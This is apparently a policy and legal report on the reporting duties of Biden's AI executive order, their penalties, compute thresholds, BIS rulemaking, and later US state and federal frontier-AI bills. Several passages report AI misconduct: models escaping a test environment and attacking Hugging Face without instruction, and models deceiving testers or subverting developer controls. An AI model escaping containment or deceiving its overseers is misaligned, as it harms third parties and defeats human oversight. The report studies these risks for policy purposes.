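California acted first with SB 53, which was signed in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, about 26 months after Biden signed the order and nearly a year after Trump revoked it. The law requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also protects whistleblowers. Most of these requirements concern disclosure, but a large developer can also face a civil penalty if it doesn't follow its published framework. Each developer writes its own framework, and no official has to approve the framework or the model.

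New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond disclosure by providing for audits, in which an outsider checks whether the company's account of itself is true. None of these measures resembles the licensing that many of the order's critics wanted.

Utah's HB 286 failed for reasons that had little to do with a lack of information. The bill, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, covered developers that trained models using more than 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill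 and considered it unfixable, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia told a panel in December that he would bring it back.

### What Congress did next

While the order was still in force, Congress had a bill before it that could have served as a second stage. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a Senate bill, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. At least every two years, the Commerce Secretary would have had to recommend any changes needed to the definition of a covered model as models became more able to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. This is quite close to what defenders of a staged approach say they want, but the bill did not become law.

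The June 2026 draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It combined new federal duties with a three-year bar on state frontier-safety laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026) says the bill's duties are tiered by developer size and include independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments.

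*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) goes well beyond the order. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. It provides for licensed "independent verification organizations", which would continually assess the largest developers, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. Developers would also have to report some incidents in which nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, lists theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls.

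The FRONTIER Act also contains the power to halt a model, which the order lacked. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Developers would still not need a licence before training or releasing a model, so the government would have to find a danger and step in.

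Several other bills address some of the same issues. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Moran, 2026) would give developers seven days to report certain activity by their models. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes two stricter bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency existed.

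None of these federal bills was in force in December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as legislating "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" more than three years after Biden signed the order. Democrats had won both houses in November, but a Republican president could still veto their bills. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which could have blocked some earlier state measures. Trahan's revision would let stronger state laws survive, but Obernolte had not agreed to it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

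On 21 July 2026, two days before the FRONTIER Act was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an account of that summer by the law firm Spencer Fane, no one had told the models to do this. It was a serious real-world attack by frontier models, though not a catastrophe, and the United States still had no federal statute designed for such attacks.

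The plan to gather information before imposing limits needed several years and the cooperation of later presidents, so it was always vulnerable to an election. A defender can fairly say that Trump interrupted the plan by revoking the order, and that he could have revoked a licensing order just as easily.

By 2026 it had also become harder than in 2023 to claim that nobody could measure danger, at least for cyberattacks. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a test of hacking ability is relatively objective, since a model either exploits a software flaw or fails to. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told security agencies to build a classified benchmark for this ability but ruled out mandatory licensing. The article concludes that the remaining obstacle to binding review was "a political choice". That slightly overstates the case, because the order's 1 August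 deadline for the benchmarking process passed without a publicly confirmed framework, as Spencer Fane noted, and biological risks are harder to measure.

Probably none of these measures drew on what developers reported under Biden's order. Companies could generally insist on confidentiality, so legislators in California and New York had no ordinary way to read the reports. Federal officials could have passed general lessons from them to Congress, but the clearest thing the later bills took from the order is the 10^26 threshold, which California's law, Utah's failed bill and the FRONTIER Act all use. The order set that number only as an interim figure, before developers had filed any reports.

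## What could happen to a company that withheld a report or reported a danger

A company that refused to report could face a fine and a court order, and its executives could go to prison. But a company that truthfully reported that its model could help someone make a biological weapon had broken no rule, and the order did not specify what would happen next. People who complain that the order had no penalties are mixing up these two situations.

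### Refusing to report

The penalties for refusing to report came from the DPA, since a president cannot create a crime by executive order. Under section 705, as codified, anyone who "willfully fails to perform any act required" commits an offence. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 to its current level in 1992.

Because the failure has to be wilful, prosecutors would generally have to prove that a company knew it was breaking the law. A company that missed a deadline by mistake, or honestly misread its duties, would have a defence. Companies, especially those building biological models, could have misread many parts of the order's definitions.

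The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would probably not have started with a prosecution. *Industrial Base Surveys* describes its usual process. A company that receives a survey must answer it completely by the deadline in the covering letter, even if it has asked for more time or signed a non-disclosure agreement. BIS can return an incomplete answer for correction, and it treats a general summary as inadequate where the survey requires specifics. A developer asked for the results of a model's bioweapons test therefore presumably could not just reply that it had found the risk acceptable.

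If the company still does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to comply, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. BIS explained this in the Federal Register (2015) when it adopted these regulations. Contempt may be the strongest sanction, because section 705 sets no limit on it and judges can impose fines that grow every day until a company obeys.

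Section 706 of the DPA lets the government go to court even before a violation happens. If it shows that a company "has engaged or is about to engage" in one, the court must grant an order. This probably didn't give the government the power to halt training, because the violation would be the failure to report, not the training run, and the natural remedy is an order to report. A government lawyer might have asked a judge to stop the training until the report arrived, but the company could then have resumed training by submitting the report.

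The government would also have had to find out that a company was withholding something. Section 705 lets the president inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. Once BIS had defined the scope and purpose of its inquiry, it could in principle have visited a developer and questioned engineers under oath about tests missing from the company's answers, but the order did not tell it to do this. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* found that BIS had mostly used section 705 to survey defence-related industries and had last assessed the AI industry in 1994.

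These penalties were designed for fairly routine questionnaires. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* survey asked sites with security clearance whether they made vacuum tubes, lathes or bearings. Its cover page carried the same warning of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

A bigger gap was that the regulations apply to companies that receive a survey or another request for information, and BIS sent its January 2024 survey only to companies it had identified as likely developers. A developer that BIS had overlooked therefore seems to have committed no offence by not reporting. BIS could also exempt companies less than a year old, a strange exception given that a new company with rich backers can afford a very large training run. The permanent rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 would have required developers to report without being asked, but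 it was not final when Trump revoked the order.

### Lying in a report

A company that answered the survey falsely would have been in much more trouble than one that refused to answer. The Justice Department's *False Statements* sets out the relevant law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, which makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement, or conceal a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", in any matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum prison term is five years, and the maximum fine is at least $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation.

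If a company found that its model could help with bioweapons and told BIS that it had found nothing, the people responsible could have faced a felony charge. Leaving the result out would have been harder to prosecute. Prosecutors could have tried the concealment clause, but they would have had to show that the company hid the result deliberately.

BIS surveys usually end with a certification in which a company official confirms that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge. That official therefore has a personal reason to ask what the red team found.

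The false-statement law works best on questions with definite answers, such as whether a company ran a certain test and what happened. It is much less useful against a flattering description of weak precautions. Because the order did not define "safety objectives", a company's claim to have met them would be hard to prove false.

### What the fines were worth

A rough calculation suggests that the fines were small compared with the cost of training a model. The smallest cluster that a company had to report would have about 50,000 H100 chips. At its theoretical peak, it would finish a training run exactly at the order's general threshold in about 278 hours. If each chip costs $2 an hour, a round figure chosen for illustration, the cluster costs $100,000 an hour and the run costs about $28 million. A real run would cost more, because clusters fall well short of their peak and developers also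 pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

| Maximum fine for a company | Time on the cluster for the same money | Share of the run's cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (section 705 alone) | 6 minutes | 0.04% |
| $200,000 (section 705 with the general law on fines) | 2 hours | 0.7% |
| $500,000 (false statement) | 5 hours | 1.8% |

BIS's regulations and survey form mention only the $10,000 figure, but the maximum fine may be higher. A general law on fines in the U.S. Code sets default maximums for federal crimes, and the highest maximum that applies is the limit. For a crime with a maximum prison term of one year, the default is $200,000 for an organisation and $100,000 for an individual, rising to $500,000 and $250,000 if the crime causes a death. The Congressional Research Service's *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term* lists the same amounts.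 A statute can keep its own lower maximum by specifically exempting its offence from the defaults, but section 705 contains no such exemption, so the higher figures seem to apply.

The same law allows a fine of up to twice what the offender gained from the crime, or twice what other people lost. In theory, this fine could be large enough for a frontier developer to notice. But prosecutors would have to show that the company made the money by withholding the report rather than by selling the model, and a judge can reject this method if the calculation would complicate sentencing too much.

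Fines alone would have given a company little reason to report, but the other risks were more serious. Section 705 applies to "any person", so an executive who ordered staff to ignore a survey could have been personally prosecuted and imprisoned. A court order would have brought publicity as well as the risk of contempt.

Companies also risked losing government business. Federal agencies can bar a company from contracts after a conviction for making false statements, and they can be reluctant to buy from a company that is fighting them in court. BIS's survey page promises that individual responses will not affect an organisation's eligibility for government funding, but a company that refuses to respond can't rely on that promise.

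Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, a law firm's note to clients, warned that failure to comply with the proposed rule would carry "the risk of civil and criminal penalties". This overstates the civil risk, because the DPA's civil remedy is a court order to comply, which carries no fine unless the company defies it. Still, few corporate lawyers who read the warning would advise a client to ignore the survey.

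The penalties were probably enough to deter companies that wanted good relations with the federal government, as most frontier developers did at the time, but they were a much weaker deterrent for a company that expected never to get caught.

### Reporting a dangerous result

Now suppose that a developer trains a model above the threshold and answers the survey honestly. Its red team has found that the model gives people with no training in biology serious help in making a dangerous pathogen. The order gave the people involved these duties:

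- **The developer** had to report the result and any measures it had taken in response, but the order set no number of days for doing so.
- **The Commerce Department** had to require the report. It had no duty to assess the result, reply to the developer, alert another agency or warn the public, and so it had no deadline for any of these things.
- **The Secretary of Homeland Security** owed the president only the general recommendations on such models, due within 180 days of the signing. A developer's test result did not trigger them.

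Nobody had to decide whether the developer could release the model.

It is unclear when BIS would have heard about the result. The government had published no details of the reporting requirements when the Institute for Law & AI wrote its memorandum, so outsiders could not tell whether a company that discovered a danger after answering the survey had to update its answers.

BIS's proposed rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have required developers to notify BIS each quarter of any training run above the threshold that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the developer would have had 30 days to answer.

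This timetable was slow for an emergency. A developer might notify BIS on 15 April, receive its questions the same day and answer them by 15 May. If its red team then found the bioweapons problem on 20 May, the developer could wait 86 days to report the result. The next notification would be due on 15 July, and even if BIS sent its questions that day, the developer would have until 14 August to answer. BIS could ask clarifying questions in between and demand answers within seven days, but it would have to know there was something to ask about. New York's RAISE Act, by comparison, allows 72 hours for a safety incident.

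The rule also appears to have contained a drafting error. In explaining the rule, BIS said companies would report any changes to what they had told it. But under the rule's text, a developer with no further large training runs would only have had to confirm this each quarter, and its confirmation would not have prompted new questions from BIS. A danger discovered after the last training run could have gone unreported. BIS could have corrected the error in a final rule.

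### What officials could do with the report

Once BIS had the report, confidentiality would have limited what it could do with it. Its regulations treat all survey answers as confidential, even if the company doesn't request confidentiality. On its older survey form, BIS promised not to share answers outside the government except in aggregate, which suggests that it could pass them to other agencies. Experts at an agency such as the Department of Energy might then have examined the result.

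The public would normally have heard nothing about a reported danger. The Under Secretary who runs BIS could publish the information only after deciding that keeping it secret was "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Secrecy about a model that could help people make biological weapons might well meet that test, especially if the public was already using the model. An official who leaked the report out of alarm could have faced up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same maximum that section 705 sets for a company that refuses to report.

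BIS explained in the proposed rule that the results would help the government decide whether to invest in ways to "counteract the dangerous capabilities identified", or whether it needed to make sure that safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate. Skadden, another law firm, thought in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) that the information might shape future export controls or other limits on foreign access to AI models. None of these uses, though helpful, would have kept the model from American users.

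The report could also have created legal trouble for the developer. Section 705 gives a company no immunity for what it discloses. Even if BIS kept the report secret, the developer's test records would show that it knew about the danger, and lawyers for anyone harmed by the model would want those records.

### What people expected in November 2023

Officials and experts disagreed about how the government would respond to a report like this. Raimondo promised to hold companies accountable, apparently for weak precautions, but the DPA's penalties covered only missing or false reports.

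Toner's description of the outcome as "totally unclear" was more accurate. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, was much more confident. He told Henshall that the government would stop the company from deploying the model, and might even order the company to delete it. He argued that the government had recently used the DPA to make companies produce things against their will, and that it could also make them stop. His argument relied on parts of the DPA other than section 705, and Charles Blanchard, the former Air Force lawyer, doubted that those parts gave the government this power.

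Hammond and Toner could both have been right, because Toner was describing what the order specified and Hammond was predicting what a government would do in an emergency. His prediction is plausible up to a point. If officials had learned that a model could help amateurs start a pandemic, they would surely have called the company's chief executive, who would probably have delayed the release. An order to delete the model is much harder to imagine, at least without a court fight.

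If developers had believed Hammond, they would also have had a reason to hide dangerous results. A company with an alarming result would have had to choose between reporting it, and perhaps losing a model that had cost tens of millions of dollars, and hiding it at the risk of a small fine and a prosecution that might never come. It could have avoided that choice by not running the test, which the order did not require. A more severe expected response would have given companies more reason to avoid finding or reporting bad results, so critics who wanted only to add a halt power would have made the order's reports less reliable. A halt power would have needed compulsory tests and much heavier penalties for withholding their results.

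### Whether the government enforced the duties

There appears to be no public record of the government issuing a subpoena, going to court or prosecuting anyone over the AI survey. A prosecution or a contested court case would normally have become public, so it is fairly safe to conclude that neither happened. But a company might have complied quietly with a subpoena, and pressure from an official over the phone would leave even less trace.

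The lack of known cases doesn't show that the penalties were too weak to use. Every company that received the survey may have answered it properly, as one would expect if the threat of penalties worked. Some companies may instead have given poor answers that BIS failed to notice or chose not to pursue. BIS also had few companies to pursue. In September 2024, it estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that the general threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

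It is even harder to know whether any company reported a dangerous result. Confidentiality would have kept such a report from the public, and the order did not require an official response that might have revealed it.

Revoking the order did not excuse earlier violations. Section 706 preserves prosecutions for offences committed before an order under the DPA ends, and the usual time limit for federal crimes is five years. A company that wilfully refused to answer the survey in 2024 could therefore still face charges in 2026, though the administration that revoked the order has little reason to bring them.

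## Which frontier risks and models the reporting duties missed

The order's interim reporting threshold of 10^26 operations missed the models that people were using in 2024. For most of the order's fifteen months, probably no company had finished training a general-purpose model large enough to reach it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released while the order was in force, were each trained with less than two-fifths of the threshold amount.

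Officials had expected this, because they aimed the threshold at the next generation of models. Henshall reported that the computing power used to train AI models had doubled every six months for a decade. At that pace, a fivefold increase takes about 14 months. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so on that trend a model would cross the threshold in about May 2024.

### The first models over the line

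That forecast was close. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI began training GPT-4.5 in about May 2024 and finished in September, using 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip ran at 40% of a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, the run would have passed 10^26 operations after 29 days with 100,000 chips or 72 days with 40,000. It would therefore have passed that total between late May and mid-August 2024, at least five months before Trump revoked the order.

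Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute has risen. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) listed Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26. Epoch's table from around that time gave GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25. A newer version of Epoch's figures, reprinted by a website on datacentres under the title *Power & grid demand*, gives GPT-4.5 about 4 × 10^26, roughly six times as much. This report's table uses the newer figures where they exist.

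| Model | Estimated operations | Multiple of the threshold | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.2 | Out before the order |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 0.4 | Out during the order |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.4 | Out during the order |
| GPT-4.5 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 | Training during the order, release after it |
| Grok 3 | 3–5 × 10^26 | 3–5 | Training at least partly during the order, release after it |
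| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 | Out after the order |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 | Out after the order |
| GPT-5 | 6 × 10^25 | 0.6 | Out after the order |

These are outsiders' estimates, and some are little better than guesses. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch's "confident" figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, its "likely" ones by a factor of ten and its "speculative" ones by a factor of 31. Claude Opus 4's figure is speculative, so the model may not have crossed the threshold. Grok 3 would probably still be just above it even if Epoch's figure were three times too high. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026, but there may be larger ones, since developers often publish too little for anyone to make an estimate.

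The sixfold revision to the estimate of GPT-4.5's computation supports requiring developers to report it. OpenAI knew how much computation it was using in the summer of 2024, while the best outside trackers' estimates were still badly wrong the following year.

The reporting duties probably applied to both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 during development, although both models were released after the order was revoked on 20 January 2025. Companies had to report planned training as well as training under way, so OpenAI's duty should have begun before its training run did. Grok 3 would have needed about seven weeks of training even on 200,000 H100s at 40% of peak throughput, so xAI was almost certainly training it before the revocation. It is not publicly known whether either company filed a report. After the revocation, neither company had to report any tests it ran in the last weeks before release.

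### What counted as a large cluster

The separate duty to report large computing clusters also had gaps. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second needs about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical peak, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40% of that peak.

The number of chips in such a cluster is less certain because it depends on which peak speed is used. Without sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip some calculations when enough of a model's weights are zero, an H100 peaks at roughly 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a cluster needs about 101,000 of them to reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster reached its figure of about 50,000 by using the 1,979 trillion on Nvidia's datasheet, which Nvidia quotes "with sparsity". Large training runs do not normally use that feature.

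The order's text supports both readings. It refers to a "theoretical maximum computing capacity", which favours the higher speed, but adds "for training AI", which favours the lower one. It also does not specify a number format, and the H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Counting 8-bit operations at the higher speed, about 25,000 chips would be enough to reach the reporting threshold.

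The choice of whether to count sparsity affected real clusters. The reprinted Epoch data list three sites with 100,000 H100s each, belonging to xAI, Meta, and OpenAI with Microsoft. On the law firm's count, each had nearly twice the reportable capacity. Without sparsity, each falls about 1% short. The shortfall is presumably a coincidence of round numbers, but a company's lawyers could have used it to argue that its cluster didn't have to be reported.

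A developer also did not need a reportable cluster to train a reportable model. Meta had two clusters of 24,576 H100s, each less than half the law firm's figure. Either could have reached 10^26 operations in about four months at 40% of the ordinary 16-bit peak. The order counted only machines in a single datacentre, but a developer can divide a training run among several clusters, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In technical notes titled *GPT 4.5*, the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explains that the computing power it needed "was not available as part of one cluster".

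The duty to report models would still have applied in these cases, so the gap would have benefited only developers already evading that duty. A better reporting rule could have closed the gap, without any power to restrict anything, by requiring each company to report its total computing power and setting a method for counting chips.

### Why training computation is a rough guide

The larger problem with the threshold is that it could miss the most capable models. GPT-5 went to the top of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities when OpenAI released it in August 2025, yet OpenAI seems to have trained it with well under 10^26 operations. If the order and its interim threshold had still been in force, GPT-5 would probably have fallen below the threshold.

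GPT-5 used less computation than its predecessor, which was unusual for a new flagship, but most other recent leading models also fell below the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times as much computation as GPT-4, or less than about 6 × 10^25 operations.

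Several things weaken the link between the size of a training run and what the model can do.

Improving algorithms continually let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation. When Epoch infers a model's training computation from its benchmark scores, it compares the model only with similarly efficient ones, because older, less efficient models would distort the result. A fixed computation threshold doesn't adjust for efficiency, so the models below it become more capable each year.

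Developers first pre-train a model on huge amounts of data, then post-train it for particular skills. Until about September 2024, they typically used a hundred times more computation for pre-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made post-training much more productive. In Epoch's rough illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same overall performance for $20 million and $2 million. The same ninefold reduction would cut GPT-4.5's estimated 4 × 10^26 operations to about 4.4 × 10^25, less than half the threshold.

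In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch asks whether the computation used for the large model should count toward the small model's total, and the order has no rule for this. A threshold for each model also misses the experiments that precede a training run. GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 if one counts those experiments.

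**Computation at the time of use.** A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem by working on it for longer, with no further training. OpenAI's o1 and o3 used so much extra computation this way that Epoch did not try to infer their training computation from their scores. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives one estimate that OpenAI uses 44% of its computing power to run models. It also cites an Epoch researcher's calculation that pre-training at a hundred times GPT-4's scale would have occupied 800,000 H100s for months. Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to look for ways to improve performance other than larger pre-training runs.

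Developers might also have had a legal reason to stay below the threshold. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Henshall that a threshold could encourage developers to seek similar performance below it, especially if reports put trade secrets at risk. Morrison Foerster expected the same, and noted that Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below the limits in American export controls. There is no good evidence that any developer did this under the order. GPT-5 came out more than six months after the order was revoked, and Epoch attributes its modest size to market pressure, because OpenAI was short of time and could not yet apply the new methods to a larger model.

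The best defence of the threshold is that a developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will cross it. Before the run starts, the company knows how many chips it has booked and for how long, but nobody can test the model's capabilities yet. Under a rule based on dangerous capabilities alone, companies would have learned that they had a duty only after training, which is too late for early warning. Computation is also still some indication of capability, and Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. The order made the figure interim and required the Commerce Secretary to update it regularly.

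This justifies using computation as one trigger for reports. It is a less convincing defence of using computation almost alone, because officials would have needed to both raise and lower the threshold. Epoch's central projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with a plausible range of 61 to 528 for 2030. Officials would have had to raise the threshold to keep the number of reports manageable, but lower it to catch an efficient model like GPT-5.

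A lower threshold would have been better, at least at first. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks", and Epoch had found 33 models over that line by mid-2025, from about a dozen developers, several of them foreign. Officials could have handled reports on that many models, though licensing them all would have been a lot of work. They could also have added a second trigger for models that matched the leaders on agreed tests, regardless of how much computation the models took. The threshold was a defect, but a wider reporting duty would have closed most of the gap in coverage.

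### What a covered developer could still do

Even a company with a model far above the threshold could answer every question truthfully and still leave serious dangers unexamined or unaddressed.

The order did not require any company to test its models, which was its most basic gap. Companies that did test had to report less than the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model suggests. The definition mentions deception and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the White House text includes none of these in its four subjects for reports made before NIST's guidance was ready. At that stage, a company that found its model gave good advice on nerve agents or deceived its testers had no clear duty to report the finding.

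A few more words in the reporting duty would have fixed the list. The duty could also have required companies to name the important tests they had not run, which would have made skipping one embarrassing. But if a company was willing to report that it had never tested its model for help with nerve agents, officials would still not have known whether the model could provide it. They would have found out only if a rule had required the test.

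The order also required companies to describe how they protected model weights, but it set no minimum security standard. It did not expressly require them to report a theft, although the ongoing duty to report "possession" of the weights arguably covers a thief's copy. An explicit duty to report break-ins would have removed the doubt and might have helped other developers defend themselves against the same attackers. But reporting would not have recovered stolen weights, which can be copied endlessly, so a security standard was needed to protect them before a theft.

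The order was stronger on unreleased models than its critics sometimes allow. Its reporting duties did not depend on release, so they reached models that appear in no public database, including Epoch's. But the duties covered only training and development. Companies did not have to report how they used a finished model internally, for instance whether it wrote the company's own software, ran for hours without supervision, or had access to the internet. The order also did not stop a company from using an untested model in any of these ways. This omission looked minor in 2023, but in July 2026 models attacked Hugging Face from inside a company's own test environment. Reports on internal use would have told officials where such risks existed, but to keep an untested model away from the company's systems, officials would have needed a rule about what it could be connected to.

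For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the order required only a study, due within 270 days. The study was to cover how easily people could remove a model's safeguards or retrain it for harmful purposes, how much open models helped research, including safety research, and which voluntary, regulatory or international measures might manage the risks. In the meantime, companies remained free to release model weights. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the month the study was due. Its training used about 38% of the threshold amount of compute, so it did not trigger the interim reporting duties.

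Reporting is least useful for open-weight models. Advance notice of a release might have given officials a few weeks to warn the makers of vulnerable software. After the release, a report on who possesses the weights is of no use to officials, since anyone might have them. People who download a model can also modify it cheaply, without a large training run or cluster, and there may be far too many of them to survey. To prevent the release of a dangerous open-weight model, the government needed a substantive rule, such as compulsory tests before publication. The study was supposed to help answer whether the benefits of such a rule would justify the burden on research.

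The last gap was that companies controlled both the testing and how its results were described. The order required them to report the results of "any" red-team testing on the four subjects, so a company could not lawfully omit bad results. But the company chose the tests, the testers and when to stop, and it wrote up the results in its own words. A red team will usually find less in two afternoons than in two months, and a short summary can make the two efforts look alike. Commerce could have narrowed this gap by requiring companies to report their methods, hours spent and full transcripts. Government experts could then have recognised a weak test, though they could not have known what a better one would have found.

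That requires somebody other than the developer to test the model. The order came close to providing for this. It told the Department of Energy to develop tools, in consultation with private AI laboratories, for evaluating whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. But it did not require any laboratory to hand over a model, so the department could have built an excellent test for nuclear risks and still have needed a developer's permission to use it on its model.

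## How far the Commerce Department got with its reporting and cloud rules

The Commerce Department demanded its first reports from frontier developers within three months of the order's signing, but only through a single survey. It also proposed two rules, one requiring developers to report regularly and one for cloud companies with foreign customers, but had finalized neither when Trump revoked the order.

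| Date | Days since signing | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2024 | 88 | BIS issues its survey of developers |
| 28 January 2024 | 90 | Deadline for requiring developers' reports and for the first cloud proposal |
| 29 January 2024 | 91 | BIS publishes the cloud proposal |
| 29 April 2024 | 182 | Comments on the cloud proposal close |
| 11 September 2024 | 317 | BIS publishes the reporting proposal |
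| 11 October 2024 | 347 | Comments on the reporting proposal close |
| 20 January 2025 | 448 | Trump revokes the order |

BIS met or nearly met its early deadlines, but it finished neither rule before the order ended. It issued the survey two days early. It published its cloud proposal on the Monday after a Sunday deadline and included the rules on resellers, which the order did not require until 27 April. But BIS then took 229 days to get from the survey to a proposed reporting rule, and the order lasted only 101 days after comments on that rule closed. BIS had more time to finish the cloud rule, with 266 days after comments closed.

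### How BIS could demand answers without a rule

A proposed rule is a draft. The agency publishes it, takes comments, considers them, and then publishes a final version with an effective date. The White House also reviews "significant" rules, and both of these counted as significant. The law firm Steptoe pointed out to clients in *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* that the cloud proposal imposed no immediate obligations.

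BIS could send a survey without a new rule, because the DPA does not require one for each demand and BIS already had general regulations for surveying industries that matter to defence. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* cites a recent semiconductor industry survey as an example. BIS also had standing approval for such surveys under the Paperwork Reduction Act, without which the government can't penalise anyone for ignoring a questionnaire.

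The demand became news on 29 January. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, quoted Buchanan, the White House adviser, as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they’re released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar". The survey set no such bar, and Boak noted that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard in their tests. By September, the Bureau of Industry and Security was calling the survey a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

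A later complaint from industry gives some idea of what BIS asked in its survey. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, wanted BIS to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment and more on whether it had the right safeguards. It also wanted the questions to reflect that outside evaluators usually advise a company and don't decide whether a model is fit for release, and it called the survey's benchmarks imperfect. If the survey did ask about pausing, BIS was already collecting information on a subject the order never mentioned.

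### What the reporting rule would have required

The September proposal would have required quarterly notifications, due on 15 January, April, July and October, covering large clusters as well as training runs. Each would have covered plans for the next six months, so April's would have covered plans up to 15 October. Developers would have had 30 days to answer BIS's follow-up questions and 14 more to correct incomplete answers, which BIS could have sent back repeatedly. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying BIS.

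The rule would have covered American citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. BIS defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres.

BIS had to ask about everything on the order's list, and it added a broad topic for any other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. The added topic would have helped with a gap in the order, whose interim list of test subjects left out chemical and nuclear weapons. BIS's press release mentioned both. But the rule would not have required developers to run the tests or given BIS any power over a model that did badly in them. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* said the reports might justify further licensing controls on AI, so at least some lawyers saw the rule as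 a first step.

BIS also changed the definition of a large cluster. It dropped the order's single-datacentre condition, so the rule could have covered a cluster spread over several buildings, but it raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It specified that capacity should be counted without sparsity, but not which number format to use. That choice would have decided whether a site with 100,000 H100s had to report. The site's capacity would have been just below the reporting threshold if its owner counted 16-bit operations, and nearly twice the threshold if they counted 8-bit ones.

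BIS said that a multiplication combined with an addition counts as two operations when measuring a training run. A developer that counted it as one would have halved its total and could have kept a run of almost 2 × 10^26 operations below the threshold. The rule also dropped the lower threshold for biological models, because BIS planned to cover them in a separate survey.

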